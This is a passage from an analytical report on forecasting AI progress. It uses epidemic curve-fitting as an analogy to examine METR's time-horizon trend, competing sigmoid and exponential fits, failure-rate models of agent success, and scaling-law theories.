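Epidemiologists met the same problem in the spring of 2020, when everyone wanted to know whether a bend in the curve meant that lockdown was working. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added a group of confined people to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, so in the long run a fraction p/(p + q) of them remain exposed. While few people have had the disease, the number that each case infects then settles at:

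$$R_0 \times \frac{p}{p + q}$$

If R0 is 3 and 30% of people remain exposed, each case infects 0.9 others and the epidemic shrinks. If 40% remain exposed, each case infects 1.2 and exponential growth resumes at a slower pace. The curve bends in both cases while people are moving into confinement, so the bend can't show whether the epidemic will shrink or keep growing.

Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model fit the data well and gave a 26% chance that the measures then in force would bring the epidemic to a peak, and a 74% chance that they would only slow it. On 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses, and the peak came around 18 April. We can't count that peak for or against the forecast, because the conditions changed the day after the data ended.

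Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also generated an artificial epidemic from their own equations, with no noise and no missing cases, and fitted the same model to its growing phase. The fitted constants still allowed a wide range of futures, including a small chance that an uncontrolled epidemic was under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Small errors matter because exponential growth compounds them. If a modeller estimates a growth rate of 0.21 a day when the true rate is 0.20, the forecast will be 35% too high after a month and 82% too high after two.

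After the peak, with data up to 9 May, the estimates of when Spain's confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 still covered about three months. According to *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, fitting a descriptive curve to Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak could reveal its three turning points only five to ten days after they had happened. In the fits to the second wave, a change in one constant could also be largely offset by a change in another. Between 25 and 29 May, the estimated growth rate fell from 0.56 to 0.24, and the constant that sets how sharply the curve bends fell in almost the same proportion, while the projected number of cases rose only from 223 to 271.

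Chance also limits how precisely anyone can forecast an outbreak, even someone who knows every constant. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers small outbreaks that are bound to die out because each case infects fewer than one other on average. When that average is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final outbreak size is larger than its mean. One or two unusually infectious patients can account for most of the difference in size between outbreaks.

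Castro and colleagues also pointed out that logistic curves and their relatives have a built-in ceiling, so they can't represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. This matters for AI because any such curve fitted to growth that has begun to slow will always include a ceiling, whether or not the process has one.

The paper by Castro and colleagues also makes the plausibility check harder to interpret. The typical constants from the Spanish fit imply an average infectious period of about 48 days and an R0 of about 20, which is higher than most estimates for measles. Castro and colleagues fitted officially diagnosed cases with a model that leaves out much of what happens in a real epidemic. They argue that constants fitted this way are "effective" values, which absorb whatever the model omits, and that a rate measured in patients may not be the right one to put into such a model.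 An odd constant is therefore still a warning, but it may only mean that the constant doesn't measure what its name suggests.

### What unobserved groups do to the fit

Health agencies count cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but they rarely know how many people are still susceptible. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, tested how much this matters for models that combine epidemic equations with neural networks. Different histories of uncounted groups, such as the susceptible, can produce the same case counts but may lead to different futures.

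Su and colleagues ran some of their tests on simulated epidemics, so they could check forecasts against the true course. Networks trained without the SIR equations on the first fifth of an epidemic fitted that fifth almost exactly but forecast the rest poorly, even when given data on all three groups (susceptible, infected and recovered). Networks penalised for breaking the equations forecast well, and for simple SIR they did so even with data on the infected group alone. When immunity faded, so that recovered people could catch the disease again, the penalised networks still forecast well with data on every group, but with data on infections alone, their long-range forecasts and their estimates of the other groups were inaccurate.

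The equations were correct in all the tests that used them. Whether they were enough depended on how much one could infer about the rest of the system from the observed series, and adding fading immunity alone changed the result. A model with built-in equations and flexible rates did well on artificial data with fading immunity but missed the later waves of real influenza-like illness. Su and colleagues attribute this to several hidden influences, such as season and immunity, that nobody can separate using infection data alone.

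### The sigmoid that METR did not fit

The same questions arise in the dispute over METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues had horizons for only 12 frontier systems when they chose an exponential in 2025. It has two constants and accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They considered more flexible curves but thought the extra constants would be more likely to fit chance variation in the data than to improve the forecast. One of these curves, the double exponential, can be made to match an ordinary exponential very closely, so it would fit almost as well or better. They rejected a logistic curve because one can't tell from its early rise where it will level off.

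This is a good reason not to report a ceiling, but as the table above shows, it is not evidence against a nearby one. Kwa and colleagues accepted that a long-range forecast may be much more uncertain than their fit indicates, but they discussed the causes without including them in the curve.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid, or logistic S-curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. They concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, which they still called plausible.

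A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so we can work out roughly what ceiling this implied. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these gives a ceiling between three and four hours.

AI systems had already passed that level. On 19 December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives as 4 hours 50 minutes. Ge and colleagues' data did not include that system. A single estimate is weak evidence, but later ones were further above the implied ceiling. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, but even its lower end, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November the leading systems had time horizons of about a working week,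 more than ten times the ceiling, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Astral Codex Ten ranks this forecast first among its examples of people predicting too soon that a trend would level off.

The fitting method probably contributed a lot to the early midpoint. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises it in the horizon's logarithm. Suppose that a curve misses a two-hour horizon by 10%, which is 12 minutes, and puts GPT-2's two-second horizon at four seconds. The second error is ten times larger in proportion, but the first adds about 130,000 times as much to the total squared error. The last few systems therefore determine the fit almost entirely, and they happened to lie close to a straight line on a linear scale, as does the middle of a sigmoid.

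### A model of base and reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues knew that a better fit to old data could not settle the matter, so they also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their view, language models first improved because companies trained larger models on more data. Those gains levelled off, and training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept the overall trend going. They wrote the horizon as a product:

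$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr]$$

Here *d* is the release date, *b* is base ability and *r* is reasoning ability, which is set to zero for systems without reasoning training. *b* and *r* each follow their own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂, which are unrelated to the γ in SIR, set their weights. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

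A product of sigmoids can look exponential for a long time. If three technologies each double a system's horizon every year, together they multiply it by eight a year. When the first levels off, the yearly factor falls to four. It falls to two when the second levels off, and the horizon stops growing when the third does. But the horizon keeps growing as long as new technologies arrive often enough to replace the old ones. Ge and colleagues therefore read METR's line as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, and point out that the line doesn't guarantee this. This is their best argument, and later measurements have not weakened it.

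The particular forecast did less well. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. The reasoning term can at most double after its midpoint. But by November the measured horizon was above METR's long-run exponential, and so further above the two-part model. The changed tasks make the size of the miss uncertain, but the model predicted too little growth. METR's exponential was also too low, so Ge and colleagues were right that extrapolations from these data were fragile, although they had warned that the extrapolations would be too high.

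Ge and colleagues' comparison of fits can't show which shape is better. The mean squared error was 27 for the simple sigmoid, 204 for the two-part sigmoid, 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for a two-part exponential. If the reasoning term shrinks to zero, the two-part exponential becomes METR's, so its lowest possible error can't be higher than METR's. Its error was about eight times as large because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks, rather than to the values used to calculate the error. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that their models have more constants, and that all the scores come from the data used for fitting.

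The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later accepted a version as a position paper titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new title turns the original title's question into a denial, but the aim stated in the abstract is still to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts. The evidence supports that aim much better than it supports the new title.

### Four shapes, one set of data

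An online reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, examined the same question more carefully. It used a model from educational testing that jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The author tried four shapes for the rise of ability over time: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

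All four fitted about equally well. The author compared them by how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by only about six points. Their forecasts of when the 50% horizon would reach two distant lengths were much further apart:

| Shape of ability over time | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
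| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its own shape were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape is right. The test on left-out results doesn't help much either, because those results come from the same period as the rest, and a shape that fills gaps in 2025 well can still predict 2029 badly.

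The author also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date. A Bayesian fit like this one starts from a range of dates that the modeller considers possible and uses the data to narrow it. Here the range hardly changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about the date. Any such date estimated from these data mostly reflects the modeller's starting assumption.

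Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that over the whole period only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do well. The author refitted the models to all the data and found that their scores differed even less, by about three points. The older systems also added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. A kink suggests that the process changed, and if it did, the longer series is less useful for choosing a curve than its length suggests.

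The data did rule out some possibilities. The power law could have shown growth slower than exponential, but the fit did not support that. The straight-line model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That interval is narrow enough for a forecast one or two doublings ahead, but too wide to reveal a ceiling early. When a logistic curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which lengthens a doubling time of 4 months to about 4.4.

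Measurements have also become less reliable in the range where a bend would now appear. A statistician who works with METR said in the discussion that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human times from people who had done them. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and The Decoder reported that estimates in this range were not robust enough to extrapolate. The November update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the update's finding that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But a horizon of 40 hours that lies within 10% of an exponential only rules out ceilings below about 400 hours. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the curve might already have reached its midpoint.

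### When a named component is only a name

Ge and colleagues inferred both parts of their curve, base ability and a reasoning factor, from release dates and from whether each system had reasoning training, although the parts' names can make the model look mechanistic. METR measures only the product of the two, which is the horizon. If the horizon rises eightfold, base ability may have stayed the same while the reasoning factor rose eightfold, or base ability may have doubled while the reasoning factor quadrupled. The same problem arises with β and γ, except that there the data give only the difference.

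Systems without reasoning training could help separate base ability from reasoning, but there were hardly any at the frontier after September 2024. The fit put the midpoint of base ability in November 2024, just as direct evidence about it was running out. Base ability may have levelled off then, but we can't tell from the horizons, because any later improvement in the base models would appear in the data as better reasoning.

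Splitting a curve can still improve forecasts. Su and colleagues' own model, EpiNode, divides a series of infections into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and uses them to adjust the rates in a set of epidemic equations. Across five data sets, its error was 21% to 63% lower than the strongest competitor's. But the "trend" is meant to cover growing immunity, changing behaviour, new policies and the evolution of the pathogen, so it doesn't explain any of them. The model's transmission and recovery rates are plausible partly because its designers set limits on them for each disease in advance.

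A component becomes part of a mechanism when someone can measure it without using the curve it is supposed to explain. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, comes closer to this. It predicted that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, and that share can't keep growing for long. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, but companies can look up that share in their own records. Epoch AI found some indirect support for a separate effect of this training. Progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted with reinforcement learning, but not on a fourth measure of skills they had not targeted. The fourth measure had only about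 a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a reliable test.

The most direct test of the model of base and reasoning ability would be to give the same tasks to new systems with reasoning switched off, where the developer allows it. The fitted base curve was at half its ceiling in November 2024, so under this model horizons without reasoning can at most double after that date. If they have clearly more than doubled, the base curve is wrong, even if the product of the base and reasoning curves fits the data well.

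## Whether AI progress is as hidden as an epidemic

Nobody has measured base ability or reasoning ability separately from the time horizon, so both are still only names. Such a gap is easier to excuse in epidemic modelling, where modellers can only watch the totals and guess at the causes, than in AI forecasting, where modellers are missing something different.

| | Epidemic | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
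| How one step works | Biologists usually know how the disease spreads and can study it in the laboratory | Developers know exactly, because they write the rule that training follows |
| The present state | Nobody can count everyone who is infected or susceptible | Developers can record every weight and test result, but the leading companies publish only some of them |
| What drives growth | Surveys give rough figures for contacts and travel | Developers know their computing power, data and spending, but publish little |
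| How the steps add up | Roughly understood: infections rise when infectious people meet susceptible ones | Unknown to everyone: no accepted theory derives a system's abilities from its training |
| The ceiling | The population, which a census can count | Unknown to everyone, including whether there is one |

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." They believe such a theory is emerging, but accept that no unified framework yet explains why trained networks can do what they do. They see complexity as the obstacle. Researchers can read every training example and log every change to every weight (a number inside the system that training adjusts), but still have no simple description of how these produce the finished system.

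Epidemic modellers often lack a number that someone can go and collect, as researchers did by surveying HIV infections before 1990, but the missing piece in AI is an equation, and better records won't automatically yield one. AI researchers do have an advantage in looking for it, because they can train a small model twice with one thing changed. Nobody can rerun a city's outbreak, so Kermack and McKendrick had to use mice in cages.

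Forecasters outside the companies know less. They mostly have to estimate how much computing power went into each system on METR's trend line, only because the companies keep those figures private. The companies could publish them at any time. But even the companies don't know how computing power translates into ability. Neither epidemiologists nor AI forecasters can observe future decisions, such as a lockdown or a cut in spending.

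### A constant chance of failure

Several researchers have proposed parts of the missing equation. Each proposal needs to fit the data and to have constants that someone could check for plausibility.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, began with the success curve of a single system. Suppose that a long task is a chain of small ones, that failing any of them fails the whole, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute that the work would take a person. The success rate then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time:

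$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *h* is the 50% horizon, which becomes a half-life. The formula has one constant, while METR's success curve has two. It also explains why a system that can do a day's work half the time can't finish a two-day job as often. It has to succeed on both days, and the chance of that is only a quarter.

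The formula determines every other horizon from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, for example, is 0.322 times as long (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). Under METR's own curve, the ratio depends on the slope *b*. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as (1/4)^(1/b), which is 0.25 when the slope is 1. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

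That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 15 minutes is itself a reading from METR's fitted curve, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a favourable case. A blog post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, lists the slopes from METR's code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 1.01, but the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slope of 0.76, which puts its 80% horizon at 0.16 of its 50% horizon. That is half what a constant rate implies. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, so these slopes are approximate.)

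The same post offers another mechanism, in which a task is as hard as its hardest part. Imagine that the task draws one random number for each of its *n* subtasks, the AI system draws *m* numbers, where *m* stands for its ability, and the side with the highest number wins. Each of the *m* + *n* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so:

$$p = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

If *n* is proportional to task length, this is METR's logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. The fitted slopes of the 14 AI systems range from 0.71 to 1.13. Most are a little below 1, and errors in the human times would lower them in this way. Noisy data can hardly separate the two mechanisms, because the predicted 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon if every subtask matters and 0.25 if only the hardest does. In a reply to the post, Ord called the constant rate a first approximation and expected something better to replace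 it.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate by adding one more constant, *c*, which lets the risk change with task length:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^c}$$

This is the Weibull curve from survival analysis. The risk is constant if *c* is 1 and falls over time if *c* is smaller. Hamilton found values of *c* below 1 for every AI system, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption that the risk is constant.

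The change matters most for work that needs high reliability. For a system with a one-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant rate but three seconds if *c* is 0.6. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven systems and METR's logistic curve for another seven, yet by Ord's account the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

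He may have given up the constant rate too readily. The risk of failure per minute can be lower on longer tasks than on shorter ones without falling during any task. Suppose that an AI system faces a constant risk within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. The system succeeds on 58% of 20-minute tasks, 45% of 40-minute tasks and 36% of 80-minute tasks. A single constant rate that gave 58% at 20 minutes would give 34% at 40 minutes and 12% at 80. The measured risk seems to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones.

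Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any METR success curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant risk, or from tasks whose risk rises as the work goes on. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because each task has only one length.

Repeated attempts also help test whether the risk is constant within tasks. If it is, two attempts at a 20-minute task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a 40-minute task, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example, both figures are 45%. If two attempts both succeed more often than that, the risk must be rising. Zhao found such an excess for all five leading systems on METR's original 170 tasks, and for nine of ten on the enlarged suite. But none of the ten showed it clearly when Zhao kept only tasks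 with times recorded from people. This is mild evidence for a rising risk, the opposite of what Hamilton's values suggest.

Even that reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous answer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger gap on chains of 48 and 96 steps. These chains are very different from software engineering, but they show that a task can be harder from the start because it is long. METR's results can't distinguish this effect from a risk that builds up along the way.

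### Measuring the risk step by step

The failure rate is easier to measure on tasks with steps that researchers can count. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps that a model completes without error half the time is:

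$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

An accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps, and an accuracy of 99.9% gives 693. Small gains in accuracy can therefore produce large gains in horizon, which may be one reason horizons keep rising while scores on short tests level off.

Accuracy did not stay constant in this experiment. The best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step but had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering, so the constant rate may suit recent systems better than older ones.

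In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on four artificial tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate described the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Yet accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because part of the fall in accuracy comes after a first mistake, when the attempt would already have failed in Ord's model.

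On such tasks, researchers can measure the constant in Ord's formula independently, by measuring accuracy on single steps, using it to predict the horizon and comparing the prediction with long runs. They can't yet do this on METR's tasks, because there is no agreed way to divide a software project into steps, and the rate per minute is calculated from the same successes and failures as the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, whereas a constant risk per minute would make the longer tasks harder. Zhao suggests recording whether each attempt is still correct at fixed checkpoints. This would take little extra work on a benchmark that already repeats its runs, although the tasks would also need openings of comparable difficulty.

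Ord's formula doesn't explain why the half-life of new systems keeps doubling, so even a perfect version of it would leave METR's trend line unexplained.

### From training data to longer horizons

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, tries to fill that gap. He treats a task's length as a rough count of its subtasks, and lets *P* be the share of subtasks a system can't do. The system then completes a task of *n* subtasks with probability (1 − *P*)^*n*, and its 50% horizon is about 0.69/*P* subtasks. If *P* is 2%, the horizon is about 34 subtasks, and halving *P* roughly doubles the horizon.

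His guess is that *P* falls as a power of the relevant data, *D*, that a system has learned from:

$$P \propto D^{-a} \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \propto D^{a}$$

If developers multiply their data by a constant factor each year, the horizon grows exponentially, as METR observed. This explains the growth by the amount of data, without using the date. Sourbut compares this with the history of computer chips, where Moore's law relates progress to the date and Wright's law relates falling costs to the number of units produced. Forecasters can therefore use Wright's law to predict what happens if production slows.

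Sourbut's account resembles Ord's, but it explains why repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result, which chance failures do not. A system that can't do one of the subtasks will fail every time. Zhao reports that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This fits the idea that systems mostly either have or lack what a task needs, though Sourbut allows for subtasks that sometimes succeed.

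Sourbut makes two predictions that don't follow from METR's line. The first is that growth will slow "quite soon". Companies have used up much of the easily available text and now generate data by having models practise on tasks that a computer can check, which takes computing power. He thinks this computing power has been growing about tenfold a year, but that its growth could slow to fourfold a year as early as 2026 and might eventually fall to only 1.5-fold.

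Suppose that data grow tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every six months. The horizon then quadruples for each tenfold increase in data, so *a* in the formula is about 0.6. If *a* stays the same and data growth slows to fourfold a year, the doubling time rises to about ten months, and if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, to nearly three years.

No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Sourbut, writing in May, didn't say when the slowdown would come or how large it would be, so half a year of fast growth is only weak evidence against the prediction.

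The second prediction is that practice in software and mathematics will not transfer much to fields such as medicine or robotics. Sourbut infers this partly from how well the subtask formula fits, but the inference seems weak. The formula describes what share of subtasks a system can't do, and that share could fall in medicine because of either medical data or better general reasoning. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics is better support, though still limited.

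The main difficulty is measuring Sourbut's *D* independently. Developers can count the words and practice runs that go into training, and a company could publish both counts with each new system. But *D* includes only relevant data, and Sourbut names deciding what is relevant as one of the hardest problems. Without a rule fixed in advance, the account can fit any result, because someone could explain slower growth in horizons by saying the data was less relevant, or faster growth by saying it was more relevant. The account also leaves out the gains from letting a system reason for longer, which METR's estimates include. For now, the account is a good hypothesis about which records to ask for.

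### Why training loss falls

The most developed theories concern an earlier stage, in which developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it does this. For many years researchers have found that the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, model size and computing power. These relationships, called scaling laws, began as descriptive curves, and several groups are now trying to derive them.

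Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, assume that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back. The statistical link between two words weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−*v*). In a training set of *D* words, chance produces false links of size about *D*^(−1/2). A model can learn only links that stand out from this noise, so its useful memory extends to a distance of about *D*^(1/(2*v*)). Seeing more context also makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty above its minimum falls as *n*^(−*u*). Putting the two together gives:

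$$\text{loss} - \text{minimum} \;\propto\; D^{-u/(2v)}$$

They measured *u* and *v* for two collections of text. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by AI, *u* is 0.325 and *v* is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should therefore remove about 35% of the avoidable loss. For Wikipedia articles the exponent is 0.141, so the reduction is about 28%. The losses of models they trained from scratch matched both predictions over most of the range.

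This is the closest equivalent in AI to a doctor measuring a patient's infectious period directly. Nobody adjusted *u* or *v* to match the loss curve. But *u* is not fully independent of it, because *u* comes from the predictions of trained models, whereas *v* comes from counting words. Still, models with quite different designs gave almost the same *u*, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The tests covered only small models and contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading systems train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

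Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive different exponents from the design of the models. In their theory, the part of the loss that depends on data falls as *D*^(−1/3) for almost any text, because models learn more and more slowly as their predictions approach certainty. With *C* for computing power, divided in the best way between data and model size, the result is:

$$\text{loss} - \text{minimum} = \frac{k}{C^{1/6}}$$

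Ten times the computing power should remove about 32% of the avoidable loss. The data exponent is close to the 0.28 and 0.37 that two analyses of a well-known set of models found, and well above those of Cagnetta and colleagues. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with text statistics governing early training and their own mechanism later training. They can't yet derive the coefficient *k*, so a forecaster who accepts their theory knows the slope of the curve but still has to fit its height.

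Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, question the popular idea that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents may not be universal and can depend on how researchers prepare the data. This disagreement is healthy because the theories give different values for quantities that experimenters can measure.

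### From loss to tasks

A lower loss means better predictions of text, but a forecaster can't infer from it whether a system can repair a database. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict test scores from loss and found the scores followed a simple trend closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some abilities also appear suddenly as models grow, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that these are hard to predict because smaller models all perform alike.

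*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on the more encouraging result that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when their size and design differ. This makes loss useful for comparing two models, but less useful for forecasting, because we may not know which abilities go with a loss that no model has yet reached. Companies also change their data from one system to the next, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that different data can give different test results for the same computing power.

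A full mechanism for METR's trend would have to link spending to computing power, computing power to loss, loss to success on tasks, and success on tasks to the time horizon. Theories of scaling laws cover only the second link, and only for the first phase of training. They don't cover the later phase, reinforcement learning, which has contributed much of the recent progress. These theories offer real mechanisms with constants that people can check, but we can't yet use them to predict when a system will manage a month-long project.

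### What interpretability can add

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside trained networks. If they could use these computations to tell which skills a system has and how reliable each one is, they could supply the independent measurements that Ord's and Sourbut's accounts need. They can't yet do this for a whole system. One useful finding so far is superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other. In Liu and Gore's theory, the loss falls as models get wider because this interference shrinks.

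Drawing on interpretability work, Sinha and colleagues suggested that larger models might last longer on repetitive tasks because they contain several copies of the same circuit, which correct each other's errors. They tried to imitate this by combining several answers from one model, but did not get the same gains. The idea may still be right, since combining final answers only crudely imitates circuits inside a network. But a plausible explanation of what happens inside a model needs the same testing as any other proposed mechanism.

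Simon and colleagues hope that interpretability will become the biology of deep learning, alongside a physics of the training process. Forecasting mainly needs the physics, because interpretability researchers can examine only systems that exist, and a forecast for 2030 is about systems that haven't been trained yet. Similarly, a virologist may know exactly how a virus enters a cell but be unable to predict how many people will catch it next winter.

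### If nobody can supply the mechanism

No one can yet write down a mechanism for AI progress, so one response is to stop requiring forecasts to include one. People who must plan for AI need some forecast, and it seems pointless to reject every available one for lacking something no one can provide. Scientists have also long relied on regularities before they could explain them. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them.

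The opposite response is to keep asking for a mechanism and to have less confidence in a curve that lacks one, even when there is a good reason it is missing. Hamilton takes this view of predictions about very long tasks. He says that researchers in biology know enough about why animals fall ill to prefer one survival curve to another. Because we know less about why AI systems fail, he argues, "we should be agnostic about predictions around longer times".

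The second response is better for forecasts far beyond the data. Kepler's laws rested on many orbits of several planets under conditions that hardly changed, while METR's trend is a single series from an industry that keeps changing its methods. The lack of a mechanism also matters in practice, because curves that fit the same results equally well give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of twenty. But the first response is right about the next doubling or two, where a trend's record can justify trusting it. Forecasters who trust the trend less should widen their range of dates, both earlier and later, around whatever central estimate the evidence supports.

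Both responses also take "cannot" too literally. Companies could publish the computing power, the amount of practice data and the measured speed-up of research for each new system, and outsiders could then test a formula like Sourbut's against several years of horizons. Evaluators could add checkpoints to long tasks to find out where attempts fail. Forecasters who lack these figures have a reason to ask for them. But companies couldn't disclose how a given loss turns into the ability to do a given job, because they don't know either.

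## Whether capability scores measure a quantity as death counts do

Even if researchers found an equation linking training to ability, it would have to predict some quantity, and it isn't clear that capability is one. Every variable in the SIR equations counts people. Deaths in two districts of Bombay can be added to give the total for both, and anyone who leaves one group enters the next, so the susceptible, infected and removed groups always sum to the population. Bacaër's check on the Bombay curve relied on comparing two counts of people. The fit gave 57,000 susceptible people, which looks odd in a city of about a million.

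Capability scores can't be added up or checked against a total as death counts can. Two AI systems that can each do one-hour tasks don't add up to one that can do two-hour tasks. The extrapolation of Epoch AI's index reaches 4.4 in October 2028, but that score isn't a share of any total, so nobody can call it too high in the way that Bacaër could call 57,000 too low. AI tests do begin with counts, such as five successes in eight attempts at a task. But when an evaluator combines thousands of these counts into a single estimate of ability, the result depends on the choice of tests and of statistical model.

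### One record of progress, three shapes

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks that AI capability has no such scale.

The three invented systems from the start of the report show why this matters. Their horizons were 10, 40 and 160 minutes. Suppose that horizons go on quadrupling for another two years:

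| Leading system in January | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, in minutes | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 |
| Logarithm of the horizon (base 2) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Success on 80-minute tasks | 11% | 33% | 67% | 89% | 97% |

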